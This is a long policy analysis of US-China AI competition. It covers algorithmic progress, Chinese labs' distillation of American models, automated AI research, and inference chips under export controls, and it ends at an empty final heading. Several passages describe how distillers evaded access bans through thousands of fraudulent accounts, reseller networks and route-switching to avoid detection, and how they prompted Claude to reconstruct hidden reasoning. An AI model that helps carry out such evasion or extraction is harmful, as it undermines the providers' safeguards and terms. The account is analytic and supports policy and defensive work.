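OpenAI's data suggest that algorithmic progress has sped up. In November the company published a record of its models' pretraining loss on OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a raw model predicts text it hasn't seen. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

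More compute alone is very unlikely to explain why the loss began falling seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before, so the loss should fall more slowly over time if compute grows at a steady rate. If OpenAI's training compute had been growing threefold a year, it would have had to start growing at least 3^7-fold, or about 2,200-fold, a year to produce the faster decline. Better algorithms or data must account for most of the change. However, the record covers only one company and one kind of text, and OpenAI's newer models may have been trained on more code like OpenAI's own.

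This helps China in one way, because export controls can't keep any fixed level of capability out of the country for long if the algorithms reach it. At a sixfold improvement a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 3 × 10^24 the year after, which is less than DeepSeek used for V3. Algorithms also spread more easily than chips, since researchers can publish them in papers or carry them in their heads.

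But labs have to find better algorithms first, and American labs increasingly use AI to do it. METR estimates that AI assistance accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that some algorithmic gains now come from compute used for automated researchers and their experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab could therefore use little compute for its final training run and still owe its lead to an enormous stock of chips, because it used them to work out how to train the model.

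How much this favours the United States depends on whether the results leak. Suppose American labs improve their algorithms sixfold a year, while Chinese labs rely entirely on their own research, with a tenth as many experiments and automated researchers. If ten times the research brings 3.2 times the progress, as in the earlier example, Chinese algorithms would improve only about 1.8-fold a year. After one year, the gap in effective compute would grow from tenfold to 34-fold, and China's lag from nine months to about fourteen.

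Chinese labs have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, so they must have been learning a lot from American labs or finding good algorithms with far fewer experiments. Learning from American labs may get harder as AI does more of the research, because automated researchers don't change jobs or talk to other labs' researchers at conferences. OpenAI's November post showed how quickly its loss was falling, so Chinese researchers know that large improvements are possible, but they may have to run the experiments again to find them.

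## How much do Chinese labs rely on American models?

Chinese labs can use American models in three ways. Engineers write code with them, researchers get help with planning and running experiments, and training teams distill them, which means collecting the models' answers and training their own models on those answers. Distillation is the best documented use, and it probably lets a Chinese lab get several times as much out of its compute. But most of the evidence about its scale comes from American companies and the US government, and both have reasons to make it look large.

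### Coding tools and research assistants

The most specific claim about coding is that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write, analyse and refine its internal software. It comes from a September 2026 advisory on distillation by three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies also say Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams of developers. They published no logs, but the claim isn't surprising, since programmers everywhere use these tools.

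There is less evidence that Chinese labs use American models for research. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, claims that they use these models to speed up their own AI research and development, but it doesn't name a lab or a project. Anthropic's account of DeepSeek comes closer to an example, because it describes DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against a rubric. Grading is part of reinforcement learning, so Claude was doing research work as well as producing text to imitate.

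Using American models also gives Chinese labs access to American compute. When an engineer in Beijing sends Claude a task, it runs on Anthropic's chips, which no count of Chinese compute includes. Anthropic attributes 28.8 million exchanges with Claude over 45 days in 2026 to Alibaba. Epoch AI says MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 each. If Alibaba's exchanges were of similar length, they totalled about 5 billion tokens a day. At the earlier rate of 500,000 tokens for a researcher's working day, that would be enough for about 10,000 automated researchers. Anthropic says Alibaba was distilling Claude, not doing research, but the same access could have supplied a lot of research labour.

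### Bans and ways around them

American companies try to prevent all three uses. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in July 2024. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half Chinese-owned. Both companies' terms also restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

Chinese developers get around the bans through resellers known as "transfer stations", which pass requests to American models and hide where the requests came from. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. A reseller's customers may only want a chatbot, so these networks don't show how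 much distillation goes on.

Some Chinese labs saw the bans as a chance to win customers. After Anthropic's September 2025 announcement, Zhipu AI offered Claude users free tokens to switch to its GLM-4.5 model. Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek have also made their models work inside Claude Code, so an engineer can keep the tool and replace the model behind it. A Chinese engineer who loses access to Claude can therefore switch to the best Chinese model, and the drop in quality matters most on long and difficult tasks.

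### How distillation works

A poster by AI Village, a group at the DEF CON hacking conference, divides distillation into five steps: select, seed, steer, generate and train. A lab first picks a stronger model, the "teacher", and a skill it wants to copy. It gathers a wide range of questions that use the skill and adds instructions that make the teacher show its working. The teacher answers all the questions. The lab throws out wrong or badly written answers, for instance by running the code or checking the final number. It then trains its own model, the "student", on the rest.

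In training, the student reads each question and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. Training lowers this average:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | question, earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A token adds 0.69 to the sum if p is 0.5, but only 0.11 if p is 0.9. After many examples, the student writes much like the teacher. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for this. In the original method, the student also learns the probabilities the teacher gave to the tokens it didn't choose, but outside customers normally see only the text.

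In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on a quite small set of 10,750 examples made with OpenAI models. They selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini to get examples in two languages. Reuters found the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is paying for an expensive answer once and reusing it.

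The most valuable thing to copy from a teacher model is its reasoning. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, calls step-by-step reasoning the most expensive capability to build and finds that Chinese researchers value it most. American companies usually hide their models' full reasoning, so distillers have to reconstruct it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them. The resulting explanations are plausible but may not show how Claude reached the answers.

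Distilled models still need reinforcement learning. The student model has seen only the teacher's attempts, most of which went well, so it gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes. A student that gets each step of a 50-step task right 98% of the time, and can't recover from an error, will finish the task only 36% of the time. Reinforcement learning gives the student practice recovering because it also rewards attempts where the student made a mistake and then fixed it. Epoch AI, drawing on the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, says that reasoning well across many kinds of task typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so Chinese labs still need practice environments and the chips to run them.

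American models can also help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic says distillers use Claude to produce tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, as well as answers for their own models to copy.

### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* puts the number of accounts at almost 25,000 and notes that Alibaba did not immediately comment.

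| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, ways to rephrase politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

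Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, payment methods and the technical details attached to requests. Some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting data. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

That is good circumstantial evidence, but only Anthropic has seen the logs, and it competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls. The think tank SCSP, which supports stronger countermeasures, warns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified the counts. Even an accurate count could mislead, because 500 engineers each running a coding agent that sends 1,000 requests a day would reach 13 million exchanges in 26 days without distilling anything. Anthropic says the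 prompts were repetitive and concentrated on a few skills, unlike normal use, which makes ordinary coding a less likely explanation.

The amount of data collected also differs greatly between labs. At 7,700 tokens an exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to about 1.2 billion tokens. Epoch AI says it takes around 4 billion to distil DeepSeek's R1 into another model. The exchanges Anthropic saw were therefore probably too few to distil a whole model, though DeepSeek could have collected more data elsewhere. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around OpenAI's restrictions and collect outputs automatically. MiniMax's 100 billion tokens are less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3, but Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

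In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. He also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* reports that in July he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable for Kimi K3 and of building an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection.

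The September advisory went further. It named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Zhipu and called distillation the "critical core" of their development. Parts of it are careless. The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which didn't exist yet. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available before V3 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, after the period the agencies give. They may well have good intelligence, but this list isn't a reason to trust them.

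China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless, said distillation was a normal technique that American companies also used, and threatened countermeasures. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* in the state-run Global Times, add that the agencies gave no evidence. The ministry had responded similarly in July to the accusation about Kimi K3. In the introduction to its translation of the ministry's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, CSET notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that companies in both countries distil widely.

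The flat denial is hard to reconcile with the Chinese papers that Reuters found. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that the practice exists, but not that DeepSeek or Moonshot used fake accounts on a huge scale. Reuters also found that Beijing encourages companies to distil models for use in manufacturing, but does not tell them to use American ones.

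### How much is distillation worth?

DeepSeek published the most useful experiment. In January 2025 it used R1 as the teacher for several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Both teacher and students were Chinese, so nobody had to hide anything. Epoch AI compares the results by size:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (maths contest) | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
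| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model kept about nine-tenths of the AIME score of its teacher, R1, but the smallest kept barely a third. The smallest model's GPQA score overstates its ability, because guessing among the four options gets 25%. It beat guessing by only 9 points, compared with 46 for R1. It still got 84% on MATH, which has easier problems.

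Small students learn less partly because they have fewer parameters to store facts in. R1, the teacher, has 671 billion parameters in total, and even the largest student had only a twentieth as many. A student can learn to set out a calculation from a few thousand examples, but it may not have room for the knowledge needed to answer questions on organic chemistry. It also does less computation for each token, so it may not be able to reproduce a step that the teacher does easily.

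DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model using reinforcement learning without a teacher. It scored 47% on AIME, compared with 73% for the distilled version, which also took less compute to train. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap in compute several times smaller but doesn't close it. It bases this on the R1 results and two other cases. Olmo 3, an open American model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of the method. OpenAI's small models are probably several times smaller than the models it distilled them from, and they do only slightly worse on many tests. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini just 56% of the time.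 But the small models often fail at tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge, and distilled models may be better at benchmarks than at other tasks.

IFP cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation would add about seven months to the US lead, which IFP puts at eight months. The estimate fits Epoch's guess. If effective compute grows 20-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation, seven months of growth would multiply it by about 5.7. A threefold gain would be worth a little over four months.

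The total, which puts China 15 months behind without distillation, is harder to believe. A 15-month lag implies a 42-fold gap in effective compute. The gap in accessible compute is only about tenfold, so Chinese labs' own methods would have to be about a quarter as efficient as American ones. That's possible, since American labs can run more experiments, but DeepSeek's published work suggests its engineers are better than that. The estimate also seems to assume that labs would do nothing to replace distillation. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that they distil mainly because they lack training data. If so, a lab that lost access to Claude could pay people to write examples or generate them with its own models, and would lose less than seven months.

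Some American groups attribute even more of China's progress to distillation. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that China's steady lag of a few months looks more like a cycle of copying than independent invention. But a constant compute gap would also produce a steady lag if both countries improved at the same rate, so the lag doesn't favour either explanation.

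People who know the Chinese labs well are more cautious. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that distillation can improve a model only so much, and pointed to real innovations in Chinese papers. Helen Toner (2026), lead author of *When AI Builds AI*, told senators it would be a mistake to base policy on the idea that Chinese advances come solely from theft. If distillation is worth a factor of three to six, all of these statements could be true, but not the claim that it is the "critical core".

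### Can American companies stop it?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information on suspected distillers in April 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Fudan University's account of a Bloomberg report. This helps because a lab that one company blocks can switch to another company's models. Antitrust law may discourage competitors from sharing more, and IFP wants the government to promise not to prosecute them for it.

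The September advisory also recommends subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers to make those answers worse training data. A paying customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get bad answers. Toner warns that some countermeasures could make American companies less competitive or take resources away from work on other security threats.

The law on distillation is unclear. Osmonbekov (2026) points out that distillation itself is legal and that American export controls didn't cover it as of June. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill against it in the spring. In July, US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, who said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubts that Washington's plans will worry the Chinese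 labs much.

Chip controls may be a more reliable countermeasure. IFP argues that the smaller a Chinese student model is compared with its American teacher model, the less it can learn, and the Qwen results support this. A lab short of chips can collect as many answers as it likes from American models and still be unable to train or serve a model big enough to make full use of them.

### How far have Chinese labs automated their own research?

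Chinese labs already use their own models to make practice tasks, which is an expensive part of the work. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a system that generated tool-using tasks with more than 3,000 real tools and 20,000 invented ones, and used models to play the users and judge the results. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 describes agents that built over 1,800 practice environments with 85,000 tasks. That is a similar scale to the American developer at the 2025 CSET workshop, who had made around a thousand environments.

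When MiniMax released its M2.7 model in March 2026, it said the model handled 30% to 50% of the workflow in its reinforcement-learning team, including reading logs, fixing bugs and analysing results, while people made the important decisions. MiniMax also let M2.7 improve the software that the model uses for coding. After more than 100 rounds of changes and tests, the score on MiniMax's internal benchmark had risen 30%. The 30% to 50% figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because Anthropic counted only work that the AI led, across the whole company, while MiniMax described one team and didn't say how it measured its share.

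The best-known Chinese attempt to automate AI research is ASI-Arch, which researchers in Shanghai described in a July 2025 paper, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. One agent proposed a new design for attention and wrote the code, another trained a small model with it and fixed errors, and a third analysed the results for the next round. The system ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 GPU hours and found 106 designs that the researchers considered better than the best existing ones of their type.

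Other researchers thought the title was absurd, since AlphaGo beat the world's best players and ASI-Arch found modest improvements in very small models. The first tests used models with about 20 million parameters, and the largest had about 340 million. Kimi K2 has a trillion, about 3,000 times as many as the largest test model, and many designs that improve small models don't improve large ones. With so many designs tried on the same tests, some will also win by luck. The paper claims a "scaling law" for discovery because the number of winning designs rose steadily with compute. That shows the system didn't run out of variations, but not that the later ones were any better.

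ASI-Arch shows that a Chinese group could automate a whole research loop with little compute. It used 20,000 GPU hours, less than 1% of what DeepSeek used for the final training run of V3. But people chose the problem, the tests and the papers that the agents learned from, as they did in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervision.

Distillation may also help Chinese labs catch up in automation. Anthropic says they sought skills such as coding, tool use and long tasks, which an automated researcher needs. MiniMax, which makes the most ambitious claims about automation, is also the company that Anthropic says it caught collecting 13 million exchanges on coding and tool use. If both companies' claims are true, some of MiniMax's automated research labour comes from Claude, even when it runs on MiniMax's chips.

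### If the best models stay inside American labs

Epoch AI points out that American labs could keep their strongest models to themselves or offer them only to a few chosen customers. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Chen and Li report that the US government has also used export controls to temporarily restrict foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

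If an American lab kept its best research model internal, Chinese labs would lose all three uses of it. They could still distil released models, but these would be older or weaker. Suppose the American lab uses a new model internally for six months before releasing it, and a Chinese lab then takes four months to copy it. The Chinese lab is ten months behind, and for the first six of those months the American lab has had a better automated researcher working on its next model.

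Companies have a strong reason not to wait that long, because they need customers to pay for their chips. But a lab could sell a smaller version and keep the full model for research, which becomes more attractive as AI gets better at research. Keeping a model private would not stop someone from stealing its weights. IFP says American companies can't currently prevent a capable state from doing this, and such a theft would give China the full model rather than a copy of some of its skills.

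Open-weight Chinese models can partly replace American ones. The US government can't cut off access to weights that a lab has already downloaded. Open-weight models are also better teachers than Claude, because a student model can learn from their full probabilities and reasoning as well as their text. Kimi K3 beat the best American models at front-end coding and cost roughly 40% less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But its developer, Moonshot, admitted to a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. If K3 did learn from Fable, future open models will also be weaker without access to it.

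Chinese labs may stop releasing the weights of their best models. Anthropic says the labs seem to be moving away from open weights, and Epoch AI sees signs of this at Alibaba. The labs could still use their own closed models for research, but the change would hurt smaller companies and universities that depend on other people's models.

A Chinese lab that uses Claude for its coding and experiments relies on Anthropic's compute as well as its model. If the lab replaces Claude with ten thousand copies of a Chinese model such as Kimi K3, it has to find the compute itself.

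## Which chips run automated researchers, and should China be sold them?

A lab that wants to run thousands of automated researchers needs chips with fast memory and a lot of computing power. American export rules at first restricted chips based only on computing power. Nvidia could therefore design a chip for China, the H20, that has about a seventh of the computing power of an H100 but can generate text faster for a single user. Washington has since blocked the H20, allowed it again and licensed the much stronger H200. Few H200s have reached Chinese data centres, mostly because Beijing kept them out.

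### Reading and writing

Inference has two phases, which place different demands on a chip. In the first, the model processes its prompt, which for an automated researcher might be a question and several files of code. It processes all the tokens together, so the chip loads each parameter from memory once and uses it for thousands of tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^15 operations to process 10,000 tokens. This takes at least 0.7 seconds on an H200 and 4.7 seconds on an H20. Loading the parameters takes less than 0.02 seconds on either chip, so arithmetic speed limits this phase.

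Then the model writes its answer, one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token the chip has to load all the parameters again, but it does only 140 billion operations with them, a tiny amount of work for an AI accelerator. If the lab stores each parameter in 8 bits, or one byte, the chip must read 70 GB per token. Its speed is then limited by its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data out of memory:

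tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ 70 GB

Nvidia's data sheets and Huawei's published specifications give these figures:

| Chip | Arithmetic at 8 bits (trillion operations a second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB a second |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB a second |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB a second |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB a second |
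| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB a second |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB a second |

Huawei announced the figures for its two 950 chips in September 2025, before either was on sale, so the finished products may differ.

Dividing each chip's memory bandwidth by 70 GB gives a ceiling of 57 tokens a second on an H20, 48 on an H100 and 69 on an H200. The ceiling is 46 on Huawei's 910C and only 23 on its 950PR, but Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for reading prompts and for recommendation systems. The 950DT, which Huawei planned for the end of 2026 and designed for generating text and training, would match the H20.

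### Serving many streams at once

A chip that wrote for one user at a time would leave most of its arithmetic idle. Operators therefore run many streams together, and the chip uses each parameter for all of them every time it loads it. With 100 streams, the time for each step is whichever of these is longer:

- loading the parameters, which takes 70 GB ÷ bandwidth
- the arithmetic, which takes 100 × 140 billion operations ÷ arithmetic speed

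With 100 streams running at once, an H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to load the model's weights and 47 to do the arithmetic. The two overlap, so the chip generates 100 tokens every 47 milliseconds, or about 2,100 a second. An H100 takes 21 milliseconds to load the weights but only 7 to do the arithmetic, so it generates about 4,800 tokens a second. Arithmetic becomes the slower step above about 37 streams on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. With 300 streams, the H100 would generate nearly seven times as many tokens per second as the H20.

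But those figures leave out the lists of numbers that a model keeps for every earlier token. In a 70-billion-parameter model built like Meta's Llama 3, these lists take about 0.16 MB per token at 8 bits. A stream with 10,000 earlier tokens needs 1.6 GB, and one with 100,000 needs 16 GB. Each stream has its own lists, and the chip has to read them for every token it writes, so long texts use bandwidth as well as memory.

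In the next table, eight chips share one copy of the model. In the last two columns, the operator runs as many streams as fit in the remaining memory. The numbers are upper limits, because real systems also lose time on communication between chips.

| Tokens written per second per chip | One short stream | 100 short streams per chip | Many streams of 10,000 tokens | Many streams of 100,000 tokens |
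|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 57 | 2,100 | 1,800 | 220 |
| H100 | 48 | 4,800 | 1,800 | 180 |
| H200 | 69 | 6,900 | 2,700 | 270 |
| Ascend 910C | 46 | 4,600 | 1,800 | 180 |

(The first two columns are for a single chip holding the whole model, without the lists.)

The H20 is a poor chip for a busy chatbot with short conversations, but for long texts it writes about as fast as an H100 or faster. That suits automated researchers, but they also read a lot, and the H20 reads almost seven times slower than the H100. Software such as DeepSeek's compressed attention can also make the lists much smaller, which shifts the advantage back toward chips that can do more arithmetic.

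The H200 is the fastest of these chips at writing in every case and ties with the H100 at reading. It also holds almost twice as much text as the H100. For an automated researcher, it is clearly the best chip that the US government has been willing to license.

The 910C has strong specifications, but its memory is hard for China to replace. The RAND researcher Lennart Heim said in *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a ChinaTalk interview from around the end of 2024, that high-bandwidth memory matters more for running models than for training them. He therefore expected the American controls on this memory to hurt Chinese deployment most. The 950PR fits that prediction, since it uses memory that Huawei designed itself, with half the bandwidth of the 910C's.

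### From a shipment of chips to a number of researchers

As Heim put it, ten times the compute runs ten times as many AI "employees", but how many a given shipment of chips could run is much harder to estimate. Two reasonable methods give very different answers for 100,000 H200s.

One method counts tokens and makes four assumptions:

- The researcher is a 70-billion-parameter model working with 100,000 tokens of text, so an H200 writes at most about 270 tokens a second.
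- Reading, idle time and communication halve that, to about 137.
- A researcher's working day takes 500,000 tokens, the figure Chan and colleagues used.
- The chips run all day and do nothing else.

Each chip then generates about 12 million tokens a day, enough for 24 automated researchers, so the whole shipment could run 2.4 million of them. But a 70-billion-parameter model is small for this work. If a good automated researcher needed ten times as much chip time per token, the shipment would run 240,000.

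The other method estimates the number of chips per agent from compute spending. In Anthropic's experiment on weak supervision, each agent used about $22.50 of compute an hour. At $2 an hour per chip, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, that pays for about 11 chips. The same 100,000 H200s would then run only about 9,000 agents, though each would work around the clock, the equivalent of three human shifts.

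The two answers differ by a factor of about 270. The first counts researchers who think and write but have no chips for running experiments. The second is more realistic for a lab that wants results, because it is based on agents that did a research project, and their bill seems to have included the experiments. It may still be too low, since Anthropic may have counted compute at the prices it charges customers, which would include a profit.

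### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the export rules of October 2023. Those rules set limits mainly by total processing performance, which the November 2026 rule on remote access also uses for its threshold. The H20 scores 2,368, and a chip of its size needed a licence from 2,400. The rules did not limit memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 more of it than the H100 has.

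On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with as much memory bandwidth. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The ban lasted three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia announced on 14 July that the government had promised it licences, and in August Trump confirmed that the company would give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

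Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. The country's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, down from $4.6 billion in the quarter when the licence requirement took effect.

Trump went further on 8 December 2025 and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's level. This rule did cap memory bandwidth, at 6.5 TB a second. It also limited sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers and required exporters to certify that American buyers wouldn't have to wait. The government collects its 25% as a tariff, because the chips pass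 through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to approve Nvidia H200 exports to China faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By May the government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that a congressional committee later counted nearly 900,000 AI chips approved for China in six months. All four buyers the committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of companies allegedly linked to the Chinese military.

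Kessler, however, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) adds in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Kessler's "very small quantity" included exports to Hong Kong. Almost none of the 678,000 Nvidia accelerators that IDC counted in China in the first half of the year can therefore have been licensed H200s, so the rest must have been weaker models or chips that arrived some other way.

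Beijing let in a few H200s in August, when ByteDance and Tencent took their first deliveries. James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them must stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* says they have to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

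Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The Information had reported in July that Beijing might allow fewer than 200,000 in total, for training, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference.

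Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, told investors on 17 November that the company was "no longer shipping" them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, on how "national security dynamics" were changing its market, which hints at political pressure. But Nvidia also had a commercial reason to stop, because its chips were piling up in a warehouse.

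*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. That alone would mean little, because Nvidia had also forecast none in August (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*) and then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products there in the quarter to 25 October. If an H200 costs $25,000 to $40,000, that is 60,000 to 96,000 chips.

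This is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which would have cost at least $15 billion. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips should count as exports to China. Perhaps Nvidia or its partners still own most of the stockpile and haven't recorded the sales, or the two sources were wrong about its size.

In early December 2026 the American licences still seemed to be in place, because Rhodium Group describes their withdrawal as something Washington might do. So the United States allows the sales, but Nvidia isn't making any, and China mostly doesn't want them.

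### The case for selling

Huang made the best-known case for selling. In Rhodium Group's summary, he argues that tighter controls push China to become self-reliant sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. Sales would also bring in money. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that giving up the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

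Chip sales can make China dependent on American suppliers only if Beijing accepts that dependence, and it has resisted. It limited imports of the H20 in 2025 and of the H200 in 2026, both times after Washington had agreed to sell. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the press that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than rely on Nvidia's better products. Chinese companies clearly want to buy, but their government has overruled them, most firmly on chips for inference, where it wants Chinese chips to take over.

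Nvidia sold the H20 to China for about a year, lost the right to sell it, and got it back with a fee attached, so a Chinese planner would be unwise to build a national AI industry on American supply. A defender of sales could argue that Washington therefore never gave the policy a fair test. That may well be true, but it doesn't help the case for selling now, because Beijing has already concluded that American supply is unreliable and a new offer wouldn't make it look any safer.

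The claim that sales slow down Chinese substitutes also assumes that a Chinese company that buys an H200 buys one fewer Ascend, but when chips are scarce, it buys both. Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, told ChinaTalk in the same interview as Heim that renting an AI chip had reportedly been cheaper in China than in America, which suggested that China wasn't very short of them. But by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China wanted more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times as much as a year earlier and more than $100,000 a chip. At such prices, Huawei can probably sell everything it makes, even if Nvidia sells chips in China too. Nvidia's sales could still slow Huawei down later, once Huawei's factories produce enough for customers to have a choice.

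Chip sales to China bring in little revenue. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China were about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter. The government's 25% share of those sales would be at most about $600 million, if the tariff applied to the full price. Much more money depends on Chinese customers who rent chips abroad. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule on remote access could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. Kress said total revenue wouldn't suffer, because other customers were waiting for newer chips.

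### The case against

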